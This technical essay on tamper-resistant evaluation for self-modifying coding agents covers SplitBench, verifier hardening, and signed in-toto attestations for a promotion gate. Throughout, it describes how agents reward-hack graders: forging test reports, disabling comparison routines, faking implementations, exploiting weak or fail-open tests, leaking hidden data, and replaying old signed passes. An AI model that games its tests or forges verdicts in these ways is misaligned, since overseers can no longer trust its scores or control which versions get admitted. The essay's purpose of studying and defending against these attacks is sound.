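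Both models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (7 billion), are small and old by current standards. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 far more capable models on tasks where they can tamper with evaluation functions, so it is a better source for current tampering rates. The result for the locked evaluator depends less on the model, since edits to an unused copy have no effect.

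### Which barriers matter most

Zheng and colleagues compared six common barriers using exploits that agents had attempted. They selected 456 of more than 31,000 public benchmark runs, and human reviewers found reward hacking in 314 of them (69%). This share cannot be generalized to ordinary runs, because the selection was not random and included exploits that researchers had deliberately provoked. For each of the 178 task packages with at least one exploit, they assessed whether each barrier alone would have made the exploits impossible.

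The study divides the integrity of an evaluation into seven dimensions. Four of them concern the boundary between agent and grader:

- observation: protected data stay hidden from the agent
- authority: the agent cannot control anything that belongs to the grader
- handoff: only declared files reach the grader
- reward provenance: the score comes from the grader's own output

The other three are failure handling, control of information and leftovers between runs, and semantic adequacy (whether passing the test means what its designers intended).

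| Barrier used alone | Share of exposed packages it would have secured |
|---|---|
| Separate environment for the verifier | 82–95% on each of the four boundary dimensions |
| Verifier files hidden until grading | most of the separate verifier's effect on observation |
| Restricted user account for the agent | about half on observation and on authority |
| Read-only task files | about a third on authority |
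| Limits on system calls and privileges | 2% |
| No outgoing network access | 2% |

The separate verifier did far better than the other barriers, and it was the only one that secured any packages on handoff, reward provenance or leftovers between runs. The remaining exploits used channels that the task required. Some agents found protected information in a mailbox or chat database they were supposed to use, and others put a harmful payload inside a declared file, as in the Lean task.

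The barriers at the bottom of the table may still matter despite their low figures. The comparison works out which past exploits each barrier would have prevented, but no agent ran again with the barrier in place. Most of these agents had easier routes on the local machine and little reason to use the network. Once a separate verifier closes the local routes, an agent may turn to the network more often. Starting each trial in a fresh environment would have prevented none of the exploits, but a benchmark agent gains nothing by leaving files for the next run, whereas later versions in a self-modification loop can benefit from them.

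Separation also produces better evidence about the exploits that remain. BenchShield records from the host's side which files crossed the boundary, what the verifier read and where the score came from. In a test of 144 runs, it reached a verdict on 126 and was right on 121 of them (96%). It certified no exploit as clean but wrongly flagged three honest runs. A language model that saw only the task, the agent's actions and the outcome was right 36% of the time on a separate sample. That is worse than guessing, so the sample or the labels may account for part of the difference in accuracy.

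None of the barriers improved failure handling or semantic adequacy. A grader fails open if it treats a crash, a timeout or an unreadable result as a pass. In the 500-task example, if the version that solves 240 tasks crashes on 60 of the others, a grader that fails open would count 300 as solved, even if it ran in a separate cloud account. Isolation can stop an agent from causing some of these failures. In 21 of the recorded exploits, control over trusted files led directly to a fail-open evaluation. But an accidental crash would still count as a pass, so the grader should count a task as solved only when it has positively confirmed the answer. Isolation does not fix weak criteria either, which need better tests.

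## Who decides the verdict when the tested code controls the runner?

A component outside the runner has to decide the verdict, because the tested code can fake anything the runner reports. If a signer relies on a faked report, it puts a valid signature on a false statement. SplitBench, the grading framework from Houlamy and colleagues, takes only the code's return values from the runner and compares them with the expected values outside it.

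### Why a test report proves little

In an ordinary software test, a single file holds an input, the expected result and the check that compares the actual result with the expected one. The test program loads this file together with the code under test, calls the code with the input, runs the check and prints a line such as "passed". It may also write a total to a file.

Isolating the runner does not protect this report, because the candidate enters through the permitted handover and the test program starts it. The candidate's code then shares a machine, and often a process, with the comparison, so it can change the comparison, the printed line or the total. In the 500-task example, a runner with a clean image and no network could still return "300 of 500" for a version that solves 240, and the gate would admit it.

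The weakness is common. Houlamy and colleagues cite an automated auditor, BenchJack, that earned near-perfect scores on nine of ten well-known benchmarks without doing the tasks.

Testing a new version of a self-modifying coding agent means running it on each task and, usually, running the program it writes as a solution. Either could falsify the result, so the grader can trust neither the new version's claim to have solved a task nor a test report from a machine on which its solution ran.

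### What programming contests learned

Organizers of programming contests faced this problem long before coding agents existed. Their systems compile contestants' programs, run them on test inputs and check the outputs, and some contestants cheat. *Security of Grading Systems* (Mareš, 2021) describes a design, used by the International Olympiad in Informatics since 2010, in which contestants write functions and a small checking program calls them. The functions and the checking program run in one process and share its memory.

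Mareš gives a guessing game as an example. The checker picks a secret whole number between 0 and 1,000,000, and the contestant's code must find it with at most 20 questions of the form "is it less than x?". Twenty questions are just enough if each one halves the range, because 2^20 = 1,048,576. The checker keeps the secret number and the question count in shared memory, where the contestant's code can reach both. If the code resets the count, it can ask any number of questions and still appear to have kept to 20.

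The organizers tried to hide the checker by giving its internal functions cryptic names. They also had it write a secret string at the start of its output to show that the output came from the checker. Some cheats still succeeded. Code in the same process as the checker can use the secret string itself or alter the output after the string is written. Signing results with a key stored on the runner has much the same weakness, even if the cryptography is stronger.

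Mareš concludes that nobody can maintain a proper security boundary between two machine-code programs in one process. For tasks that read an input and produce an output, he recommends doing all correctness checks outside the sandbox, after the submitted program has stopped. For interactive tasks, a separate grader outside the sandbox should exchange messages with the program. Where messages are too slow and the grader and program must share memory, the grader should copy the data before checking it, so that the program cannot change it after the check and before it is used.

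A contest submission is a single program, whereas a coding agent may change many files in a large project. Existing benchmarks also already have thousands of tests that mix inputs with expected results. SplitBench applies Mareš's principle to these benchmarks.

### Inputs go in, values come out

SplitBench divides each task's tests into cases. A case is one test, or a group of tests that the original benchmark runs together. The trusted grader, which SplitBench calls the Oracle, handles each case as follows:

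1. The grader separates the test inputs from the expected results. The inputs form the challenge, and the expected results stay with the grader. If the original test uses random inputs, the grader derives them from a secret number that the operator chooses for each run, so an agent that has read the grading code still cannot predict them.
2. SplitBench starts a fresh runner that contains the candidate. Work that needs no challenge, such as compiling the candidate, happens once beforehand, and every runner starts from its own copy of the result.
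3. An adapter, a small program inside the runner, feeds the challenge to the candidate's code and collects the values that come back. The adapter contains no expected results and judges nothing.
4. The adapter returns these values as an observation, in a format with a fixed list of fields and a limit on the size of each. SplitBench checks the format against its own copy of the rules. It also records for itself which case the observation belongs to, so a candidate cannot pass off one case's values as another's.
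5. The grader compares the values with the expected results and decides whether the case passes.
6. SplitBench destroys the runner.

The candidate passes a task only if it passes every case. If the adapter crashes, runs out of time or memory, or returns a malformed observation, the case fails, because the candidate may have caused the error. If the container software breaks down, the attempt has no verdict, and the operator cannot count it as a pass.

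The strict format protects the grader, which has to read data from a hostile source. An early version of one task's grading code used a number from the candidate to decide how much memory to reserve, so a candidate could have exhausted the host's memory by returning a huge number. SplitBench now runs each task's grading code in its own process with limits on time and memory, and a case fails if its data make the code exceed them. Contest systems need similar limits during compilation, because a short program can keep a compiler running almost indefinitely.

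A task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, shows why each test case needs a fresh runner. The agent must write one file that works as both a Python program and a C program. The original tests run the Python code and then the compiled C code in the same environment, so the Python code can replace the compiled program with one that prints the right answer. The file can then pass even if its C code prints nothing. Separate runners prevent this by keeping the Python code from accessing the compiled program.

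A test is safest when it doesn't run any of the candidate's code. In another Terminal-Bench task, for example, the agent looks at a picture of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file. The grader reads the file, up to a size limit, and compares the moves with the expected ones.

### The "ace" test

Houlamy and colleagues illustrate the method with a task from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks in software repositories. The agent has to modify the interpreter of ABS, a small scripting language, so that programs can take every second or third character of a text. The expression `"abcdef"[::2]` has a step of 2, so the interpreter must return "ace", the characters at positions 0, 2 and 4. A step of −1 must give "fedcba", and a step of 0 must give an error.

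In the original test, the expression and the answer "ace" are in one file, which runs together with the agent's interpreter. In the SplitBench version, the challenge contains the expression but not the answer. The adapter runs the modified interpreter and returns the type and value of the result, and the grader compares both with its own data. SplitBench groups the task's 109 inputs into four cases.

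Suppose the candidate's code takes over the runner and writes the observation itself:

| Observation for `"abcdef"[::2]` | Grader's decision |
|---|---|
| the text "ace" | correct value |
| the text "abcdef" | wrong value, case fails |
| the text "passed" | wrong value, case fails |
| a report that all tests passed, with no values | malformed, case fails |
| values for only some of the inputs in the case | incomplete, case fails |
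| nothing, because the runner crashed | no observation, case fails |

The forged "passed" has no effect because the grader ignores any claim about the test's outcome. A successful forgery would have to contain "ace", but the candidate is given only the expression, so its code has to do what the task asked for to get "ace".

This protection depends on how hard the answers are to predict. If a case has k independent yes-or-no answers, a random guess passes with probability 1/2^k, or one in two for a single answer and one in 1,024 for ten. If the answers follow from the task description, a candidate can write them down without running anything. Test authors should therefore ask for values that only a working solution is likely to produce.

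### Converting existing benchmarks

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, and succeeded with 180. For each task, one AI agent rewrote the grading and another looked for ways to break it. The median cost was about $10 per task at the model's public prices. That figure excludes later corrections, made after the conversion rules changed, and the agents that coordinated the work.

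The reviewing agent objected to 173 of the 180 conversions before approving them, and in 67 tasks it found at least one security problem. Separating a test from its answers is evidently easy to get wrong, at least for Claude Opus 5.5, the model that did the conversions.

Two other models attempted the tasks without any instruction to cheat, and both graders judged the same resulting files to check that the new grading matched the old. The graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). Five of the 18 disagreements came from crashed tests that the original grader counted as passes. In 12 others, the agent had changed the test files or added tests that did not compile. The original grader used the test files as the agent left them, while SplitBench always uses the benchmark's own tests. In the remaining disagreement, the candidate behaved differently from run to run.

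Seven more comparisons are missing because two conversions wrongly rejected files that contained links. Even if all seven counted as disagreements, agreement would be 98.2%. Moving the verdict out of the runner therefore hardly changes the results for ordinary work.

The converting agents also wrote 429 attacks that tried to pass by tampering with the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them (54%) and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's zero was guaranteed, because Houlamy and colleagues admitted a conversion only after it had rejected all the attacks written for it. The 230 is more informative, since nobody selected the original graders for failing. Attacks that the converting agents had not prepared are a better test of SplitBench.

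### Attackers who know the grading code

In a second campaign, Claude Opus 5.5 tried twice to pass each of the 180 tasks without solving it, once with a general description of SplitBench and once with full knowledge of the task's adapter and grading code. It never had the expected answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, leaving 307.

| Outcome of completed attempts | General description | Full knowledge |
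|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 117 | 126 |
| Passed through weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through an error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench itself | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **139** | **168** |

The attacker failed in 75% of its completed attempts when it had full knowledge. Weak tests accounted for 47 of the 64 passes, across 34 tasks. In one of these tasks, the agent must count the tokens (word fragments) in a dataset, and the test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file. The attacker passed by submitting a file with every number below ten million. A signature on that pass would be genuine even though the answer file is useless.

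In the three faked implementations, the candidate gave the grader the expected values without building what the task required. One task asked for new statistical functions in a software library, and the candidate passed the calls to another library that already had them. In another, the candidate could work out the expected outcomes, such as an error or a blocked call, from the task and the grading code, so it wrote the observation itself. The grader compares outputs and cannot detect how the candidate produced them.

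Both conversion errors were simple mistakes. In one task, a comment in the grading code gave away the answer, and the attacker read it. The other converted task did not grade the server that the agent had to set up. Both errors passed the automated review, and Houlamy and colleagues advise operators who do not run such an attack campaign to have a person check every conversion.

They also attacked the original graders in 360 attempts. The model's safeguards interrupted 264 of these, so the sample is small and possibly unrepresentative. Of the 96 attempts that finished, 71 passed without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71.

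No attempt passed through a flaw in SplitBench, but 307 attempts by one model can rule out only fairly common flaws. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of almost 1% would still produce no successes in 307 attempts about one time in 20. At that rate, a loop that submitted 80 attacking candidates would have about a 55% chance of letting at least one through, which is a pessimistic bound rather than an estimate.

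### What SplitBench cannot yet judge

The campaign did not test the barrier around the runner. The attacker had instructions not to escape its container, attack the host machine or the network components, or gain higher privileges, because the model's safeguards would otherwise have stopped it. Houlamy and colleagues reviewed those parts of the code separately. Their results therefore show that a candidate confined to the runner has trouble forging a verdict, but they don't measure how often a candidate could break out and reach the grader. SplitBench uses Docker containers, though operators could replace them with small virtual machines without changing the rest of the design.

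SplitBench has a more immediate weakness in how it handles regression tests, which check that existing features still work. Some DeepSWE tasks have thousands of them, and converting each one would have taken a lot of work. So in 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, SplitBench accepts the original test program's report for these tests, which a candidate can forge. A forged report isn't enough to pass the task, because the grader still compares values for the new feature. But a candidate could add the feature, break something else and hide the damage.

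Operators of a gate for self-modifying agents cannot ignore this gap. A new version that often damages existing code while adding features is a worse programmer, and the score might not reveal it. Operators could convert the regression tests most likely to catch such damage, or they could drop these 87 tasks, though that would remove almost half of the converted set.

Of the 22 tasks that did not convert, 14 need something that SplitBench deliberately does not support. Four set a speed target, but the candidate controls everything in the runner, so a time measured there can't be trusted. Three others need a service that keeps running, while SplitBench copies files and starts afresh. The rest need special privileges or changes outside the folders that SplitBench can copy.

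Speed and lower cost are likely goals for a self-modifying agent, since a version that solves the same tasks with fewer model calls is an improvement. Operators who want to reward this need measurements that the version being tested cannot control. SplitBench's relay, which forwards an agent's requests to the language model, keeps a record that the agent cannot alter. Such a record could supply the number of calls.

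### Where other frameworks form the verdict

Most evaluation frameworks isolate the agent in some way, but many still form the verdict from results that the agent's code could have changed.

| Framework | Where the submitted code runs | Basis of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect AI | usually the sandbox where the agent worked | a scorer outside the sandbox, often using results from inside it |
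| Harbor, shared container | the container where the agent worked | tests that run in that container |
| Harbor, separate verifier | a second container with selected files | tests that run beside the submitted code |
| SWE-bench harness | a fresh container with the agent's changes | the log that the tests print there |
| Rewardkit Worker | the verifier's container, under a restricted account | a grader in that container, which also holds the answers |
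| SplitBench | a fresh container for each case | a comparison of values outside the container |

Inspect AI, from the UK's AI Security Institute, comes close to the SplitBench layout because its scorers run on the host. A benchmark author could write a scorer that collects values from the sandbox and compares them on the host, but the framework doesn't require this. If a scorer instead runs the tests in the sandbox and accepts the reported result, running the scorer on the host adds little protection.

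Harbor, the framework for both Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, has a basic method of copying the tests into a container and running them there. With Rewardkit, its package for writing graders, the result also goes into a file in that container, according to Harbor's documentation. In May 2026, Harbor (2026) introduced an optional separate sandbox for the verifier, which receives only files that the task's author has listed. Processes running in the agent's sandbox are not carried over, and neither is any tool that the agent replaced outside those files. DeepSWE uses this option, but it applies the agent's changes in the second sandbox before the tests start, so the submitted code and the tests are again in the same sandbox.

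SWE-bench, the set of Python tasks on which the Darwin Gödel Machine measured its progress, works similarly. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, its harness applies the agent's changes in a container, runs the repository's tests and logs everything they print. Houlamy and colleagues found that the harness reads the verdict from this log. According to a comment in the harness's code, submitted changes can print lines that look like passes. The harness catches this only if the test command ends with an error.

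According to the guide, the harness stores results under the name of the run and the task. If an operator tests a second version under the same run name, the harness returns the first version's results without testing the second. A signer could then attach the second version's digest to the first version's score, and the gate would receive a wrong result even though nobody cheated. Giving every candidate a unique run name, such as its digest, prevents this.

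The guide also counts errors separately from tasks that the harness graded. Suppose a version solves 240 tasks, fails 190 and returns no result for 70. Its score is 48% of all 500 tasks but 55.8% of the 430 graded ones, which would pass the 55% threshold. The gate has to divide by the total number of tasks it set. Otherwise, a version can raise its score by crashing on tasks it would fail anyway.

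Like SplitBench, Rewardkit Worker, which Harbor's developers proposed in October 2026, is based on the idea that submitted code should not report its own result. It runs that code under a restricted account and the grader under a separate one. Unlike SplitBench, it keeps the expected answers in the same container as the code and relies on file permissions to protect them. Each task's author decides whether to use it, and a task's test cases share one container. It should be easier to adopt than SplitBench, but an attack on the shared kernel or a mistake in the permissions could expose the answers.

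This comparison relies largely on Houlamy and colleagues, who have an interest in SplitBench looking good. Their claim to be first is also narrower than it may sound. Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark (in its hardened setting) and MirrorCode, in which agents rebuild programs from their behaviour, had already placed the grader outside the sandbox. Each did so for its own tasks, whereas SplitBench offers a way to convert other benchmarks' tests.

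### Can better tests make up for a shared runner?

Another approach leaves the tests beside the submitted code and repairs them until attacks stop working. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They first moved each task's verifier into a separate sandbox that receives only selected files. Then one AI agent searched for ways to pass without solving the task, and another repaired the verifier or allowed fewer files into the sandbox. The agents repeated this for up to 15 rounds, and the model cost averaged about $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench.

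A repair was accepted only if a reviewer found that it preserved the task, known honest solutions still passed, and a new agent could still solve the task honestly. Without these checks, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 91.2% to 71.2%, because the repairs rejected legitimate work.

A fairly small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did the hardening. Zeng and colleagues then had stronger models attack 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three attempts per task. Claude Opus 5 was the most successful when it could read the verifier's code:

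| What the attacker knew | Original | After separation | After hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Published attack patterns | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Running the tests in a separate sandbox stopped most of the published attacks but did little to stop an attacker who could read the verifier's code. Hardening helped much more against that attacker, yet nearly two-thirds of the attempts still succeeded. The separate sandbox keeps the agent's old workspace away from the tests, but the verifier still runs the submitted code in the same environment that produces the verdict.

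One task is to repair Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The attacker disabled a comparison routine that the tests relied on. The repairing agent added a separate routine, and the next attack overwrote that one too. In later rounds, the attacker made up answers, skipped tests and exited early, and the agent made another repair each time. The final version withstood all three of Opus 5's attempts, while a version repaired only once, based on attacks collected in advance, failed all three times. Repeated hardening can work, but each repair blocked only the attacks that the small model had found.

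Hardening also worked better on some tasks than on others. If every attempt had an independent 63.1% chance of success, about 95% of the hardened tasks would be exploited at least once in three attempts, but only 71.6% were. The other 28.4% resisted all three attempts, so the exploited tasks must have been easier to exploit than the average suggests. A gate could keep the resistant tasks and drop the others, provided that new attacks confirm the selection.

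Zeng and colleagues' 63.1% and SplitBench's 25% for a fully informed attacker aren't directly comparable. The tasks and attacking models differ, and SplitBench's attacker could not see the expected answers, whereas Zeng and colleagues' attacker could read the tests, which often contain them. That difference is part of SplitBench's point, because a grader can safely publish its code only if the answers are stored elsewhere.

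Moving the comparison out of the runner makes forged reports useless but does not strengthen weak tests. The hardening loop, which searches for exploits and repairs them, can strengthen tests, including those for some of the 34 weak tasks that SplitBench inherited. Operators could run the loop on tasks they have already converted, so that the repairing agent can concentrate on what the tests check and no longer has to protect them from the code running beside them.

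### What the agent learns from the verdict

Each result a grader returns reveals some information, even if nobody can forge the result. Mareš shows how contestants can use this to learn about secret test data. A submitted program reads a hidden input and then encodes part of it in the amount of time and memory it uses, which the contest system reports back. In his example, the memory figure can carry 8 bits and the time 5, so each test reveals 13 bits per submission. He advises organizers to report only summaries, such as the longest time over all tests.

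SplitBench avoids the problem by reporting nothing to the agent. A self-modification loop cannot do that, because the agent can tell what the gate decided from whether it continues from the new version. How much more it can learn depends on what else it receives. If it sees pass or fail for each of the 500 tasks, each candidate can reveal up to 500 bits about the hidden tests. The total score alone reveals at most log₂ 501, or about 9 bits, and the gate's decision reveals at most one. Over 80 candidates, the agent could learn up to 40,000 bits from per-task results, but at most 80 from the gate's decisions alone.

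An honest agent also needs detailed results to find its weaknesses. Operators can give it those results on a practice set and use a separate set of hidden tasks for the gate, which returns only the decision to admit or refuse.

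## What is signed, and how does the gate check it?

The signer signs a statement that ties a verdict to one exact candidate, one set of tests and one submission. The gate admits the candidate only if the signature is valid and every field matches what the gate expects. It has to check the fields because an old pass, or a pass for something else, also carries a valid signature.

### What a signature guarantees

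Cryptographers define the security of a signature scheme by a game. The attacker knows the public key and plays as follows:

1. The attacker picks any message and receives a valid signature on it. It may do this many times, choosing each new message after seeing the earlier signatures.
2. The attacker then presents a message m and a string s.
3. It wins if s is a valid signature on m and the signer never signed m.

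The scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. Cryptographers believe widely used schemes such as Ed25519 meet this definition. An agent could therefore read every verdict the signer has signed and still be unable to produce a valid signature on "candidate with digest d, 300 of 500, pass".

If the agent gets the signer to sign that sentence, the gate will accept it, even though the agent has not broken the signature scheme. Unforgeability covers only messages the signer never signed, so it offers no protection when the agent can choose what the signer signs. The signer should therefore take verdicts only from the trusted grader and assemble the statement itself from a few fields, instead of signing whatever text arrives.

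The definition also permits a second valid signature on an old message, and with some schemes anyone can compute one. A gate that identified used statements by their signatures could then accept the old message as a new statement. The gate therefore needs to identify each statement by something inside the signed message.

In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose signed records of coding agents' work. They caution that a valid signature does not show that a record is true or that it includes every relevant fact. In *SoK*, a survey of software supply-chain security, Okafor, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2024) describe an attack on the software company SolarWinds. The attackers inserted malicious code while the company was building its product. The company then signed the result, so customers received the altered software with a genuine signature.

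### The statement, field by field

For the version that solves 240 of the 500 tasks, the signer would sign a statement with nine fields. Each field blocks a particular misuse of a genuine signature.

| Field | Value in the example | Misuse that becomes possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate digest | d | Substitution: the pass accompanies other files |
| Test suite digest | the 500 tasks and their expected answers | Substitution: a pass on easier tests counts as a pass on these |
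| Runner image digest | the operators' clean image | Substitution: a pass comes from an image that contains solutions |
| Policy digest | "at least 275 of 500" | Rollback: a pass under an older, lower threshold still counts |
| Verdict | fail, 240 of 500 | Substitution: proof that the tests ran serves as proof of a pass |
| One-time number | a random number from the gate | Replay: an old pass works again |
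| Time | when the grader finished | Replay: an old statement passes for a recent one |
| Attempt number | 1 | Substitution: a lucky rerun passes for a first attempt |
| Signer | the signer of this gate's verdicts | Substitution: a signature from another trusted component works too |

The policy digest matters whenever the operators raise their standards. If they used to require 230 tasks and now require 275, the version that solves 240 may hold a genuine pass issued under the old policy. The signature on that pass remains valid, but its policy digest no longer matches the current policy.

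The one-time number prevents a different kind of rollback. Suppose an earlier version solved 280 tasks and took over, but the operators withdrew it a month later because it sometimes deleted users' files. The withdrawn version's files still match its signed pass, so without a one-time number, anyone could bring it back by submitting those files with that pass. The gate issues a new number for every submission, the signer includes it in the statement, and the gate accepts each number only once.

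A counter would also give every submission a different number, but an agent could predict its values. If the agent gained access to the signer for an hour, it could collect signed passes for the next thousand values and use them later. It could not do this with random numbers that the gate has not yet drawn. With 128 random bits, the chance of any repeat among a million submissions is about 1 in 10^27.

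The gate records when it issued each number, so it can reject late statements by its own clock. The signed time becomes important if someone steals the key, because the operators must then decide which statements to keep trusting, but a thief can write any date. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), a design for signed receipts of agents' actions, addresses this with a transparency log, a public list that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone remove old ones unnoticed. Operators can tell whether a receipt came before the theft from the time the log recorded it, which the thief can't backdate.

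The gate also assigns the attempt number, and the signer signs failing results as well as passing ones. Otherwise a candidate that failed four times could present its fifth result as its first. How much repeated attempts weaken a pass as evidence depends on the tests, but correcting for them requires a reliable count.

The gate has to identify the signer by the key. A name in the message doesn't prove who signed it unless the gate already has a record of which key belongs to that name. If the operators have separate keys for the practice tests and the hidden tests, the gate must accept only signatures made with the hidden-test key.

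### What the candidate digest has to cover

If something can change the agent's behaviour and the digest doesn't cover it, anyone with access can swap it after the test. The digest should therefore cover the whole harness.

The manifest, the list of files behind the digest, should be sorted and include each file's path and permissions. Sorting ensures that two machines produce the same list from the same files. Paths are included because swapping the names of two prompt files can change how the agent works without changing the contents of either.

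Prompts and settings need the same treatment as code, because one sentence in a language-model agent's prompt can have as much effect as a new function. The settings include the values the harness uses when it calls the model, such as the limit on output length and the randomness of the answers.

Dependencies are the libraries that the harness uses. A line such as "version 2.0 or later" in a settings file can install one release during the test and a different one next month, so the manifest should list exact versions with their digests. If the libraries are part of the runner image instead, the admitted version has to run on the same image. Otherwise, the pass would apply to a combination that the operators never use.

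Memory is harder because the agent may add to it during normal work. A version could solve 280 tasks with the notes it had during the test and then, once admitted, load new notes with instructions to skip its own checks. Operators can freeze memory that guides the harness and treat any change to it as a new candidate. They might leave notes about a single job out of the digest, but then the pass gives no assurance about those notes' effects.

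The model usually runs on a provider's machines, so the operators have no files to hash and can only record its name and version. Providers often offer names that always point to their newest model, so the same name can refer to different models before and after the test. Kainan and Hershman's log format has separate fields for the model that the harness requested and the model that answered. The second field is the one to compare, although it still relies on the provider to report the model accurately. If the provider changed the model without changing its name, the digest would stay the same.

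Reports in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* were still unsigned in August 2026. The planned signatures would come with digests of the test manifest, the agent's revision and the model identifiers. The plans mention no one-time number, so a gate that relied on these signed reports would need its own protection against replay.

### The in-toto statement

Operators don't have to invent a format. in-toto, an open-source framework for recording how people and machines produce software, already has one with three main layers. An envelope carries the signature, a statement identifies the artifact, and a predicate contains the claim about it. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives the statement four fields:

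- `_type`: the version of the statement format
- `subject`: the artifacts, each with one or more digests
- `predicateType`: the kind of claim
- `predicate`: the claim itself

The candidate should be the only subject of the in-toto statement. in-toto matches subjects purely by digest, so if the test suite were also a subject, the pass result would apply to it too. The digests of the suite, the image and the policy belong in the predicate.

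A subject may have several digests from different hash functions, and in-toto treats two sets of digests as matching if any one of them matches. This helps when two programs support different functions, but it also means an attacker only has to break the weakest function that the gate accepts. Attackers can create two different files with the same MD5 digest, so if the statement listed both an MD5 and a SHA-256 digest, a gate that accepted either could admit the wrong file. The specification lets the two sides agree on which functions are acceptable, and here the gate should accept only SHA-256.

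in-toto also has a standard predicate for test results. According to in-toto's code documentation, it has six fields: the result, the configuration, a web address, and lists of the tests that passed, gave warnings or failed. The configuration can hold the digests of the test suite, the runner image and the policy. But in-toto's library for the Go programming language requires such entries to have only a name, an address or a digest. An entry that identifies the test suite as "suite 3" would be valid, even if somebody had replaced the tests behind that name. The gate has to insist on the digest.

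The standard predicate has no field for the one-time number or the attempt number. Operators could add them, but under in-toto's parsing rules, programs that read statements ignore fields they don't recognize, so an ordinary checker would skip the one-time number and accept an old pass. A new predicate type that contains the test result and requires both numbers is safer, because a checker that expects the standard type will reject the statement instead of ignoring the extra fields.

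Signing a statement does not hide its contents. If the agent can read the statement, it can learn the result of every hidden task from the lists of passed and failed tests. The signer can leave out these lists and sign only the total, while the grader keeps the details in its own records.

### The envelope and its encoding

A signature covers exact bytes, but the same data can be written as many different byte sequences. Two programs may write the same data in JSON, a common text format, with different spacing or field order. One solution is to convert the data to a standard form before signing and again before checking, but any difference between the two conversions can cause an error or create a vulnerability.

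DSSE, short for Dead Simple Signing Envelope, avoids the conversion. Its envelope contains the payload as the signer wrote it, a label for the payload's type, and the signatures. The signature covers the label as well as the payload. Sigstore's *package dsse*, part of the code of an open-source signing project, gives the encoding of the signed bytes:

PAE(type, payload) = "DSSEv1" + SP + LEN(type) + SP + type + SP + LEN(payload) + SP + payload

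Here + joins two pieces of text, SP is a space and LEN is a length in bytes. PAE stands for pre-authentication encoding. The type label for in-toto statements has 28 bytes. If the payload were only `{"result":"fail"}`, which has 17, the signer would sign this text:

`DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 17 {"result":"fail"}`

The lengths mark where the type ends and the payload begins. If the signer joined the two without lengths, type "ab" with payload "c" would give the same text as type "a" with payload "bc", and one signature would be valid for both. Signing the type also prevents a program from interpreting a message signed for another purpose as a verdict.

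The envelope may also name a key, but the signature does not cover that name, so the gate can use it only to find the right key faster. After checking the signature, the gate must read the fields from the bytes it checked, because someone could have changed any other copy of the statement.

### A build record is not a test result

SLSA, or Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of requirements for building software securely. Its best-known record is provenance, which describes how an artifact was produced. In-toto's list of predicates separates this from a test result, which gives the outcome of a test run. A provenance record for the version that solves 240 tasks could be genuine and complete but still provide no evidence about its score. A gate that accepted any valid attestation about digest d would admit this version because a trusted machine had built it.

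SLSA's rules for protecting provenance are still useful for tests. SLSA's *Build* sets out levels of protection, and Build Level 3 requires a build platform to do two things beyond the lower levels:

- prevent runs from influencing one another, even within the same project
- keep the secrets that sign the provenance away from the build steps that users define

The aim is to make forging provenance require exploiting a vulnerability that is beyond most attackers' abilities. In a self-modification loop, test runs take the place of builds, and the candidate's code takes the place of the users' build steps. The isolation rule stops one candidate from leaving solutions for the next, and the rule about secrets stops a candidate from signing its own passing result.

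Under these two rules, a service could guard its key perfectly and still sign a count that the candidate's code had made up. To prevent this, a release-candidate text from SLSA also requires the build service itself to generate or verify every field of the provenance, in a part of the system that users' build steps cannot influence. A test service that followed this rule would take the count from the trusted grader and never from the runner.

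*ADR 0002*, a design decision record from the outside project attested-delivery, places GitHub's standard tool for attesting builds at Level 2 when used on its own. At that level, a compromised build step can falsify its own provenance. Level 3 requires signing in a separate reusable workflow that the build job cannot influence. By the same logic, the job that runs a candidate should not attest its result. carabiner-dev's *beaker*, an experimental tool, runs a project's tests, captures their output and records the results with in-toto's test-result predicate. It would not suit a self-modifying agent, because the agent's code could forge that output.

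SLSA also defines a record of a decision about an artifact, called a *verification summary*, which is closer to a gate's verdict. It contains a result, either "PASSED" or "FAILED", and identifies the policy behind it. The policy's address is mandatory, but its digest is only recommended. A self-modification loop should require the digest too, because someone can change the file without changing its address. The summary can also list the attestations that the checker relied on, each with its digest. A gate could issue a summary after every decision, so that an investigator can later see which attestations led it to admit a version.

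### Who should sign

Several projects now sign records of what AI agents do, and they disagree about who should hold the key. Figuera compares them:

| Project | Who signs |
|---|---|
| Agent Passport System | the agent that acts |
| Agent Receipts | the platform that runs the agent |
| Pipelock | a separate program beside the agent, under the operator's control |
| Sello | the service that receives the agent's request |

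Sello, Figuera's own design, follows the principle behind notaries, that a record should come from someone who was present but is independent of the person it concerns. An agent's own log isn't independent because the code that misbehaves also writes the log.

In a test gate, the trusted grader and the signer act as the notary. The grader receives the candidate's outputs directly and has no stake in the score. Figuera's design also protects against dishonest operators of the agent. A gate usually does not need that protection, because the operators run it to protect themselves. A signer under their control is enough to keep the agent from forging a pass. Outsiders who later want to verify the agent's history would have to trust the operators or ask for a signer that the operators do not control.

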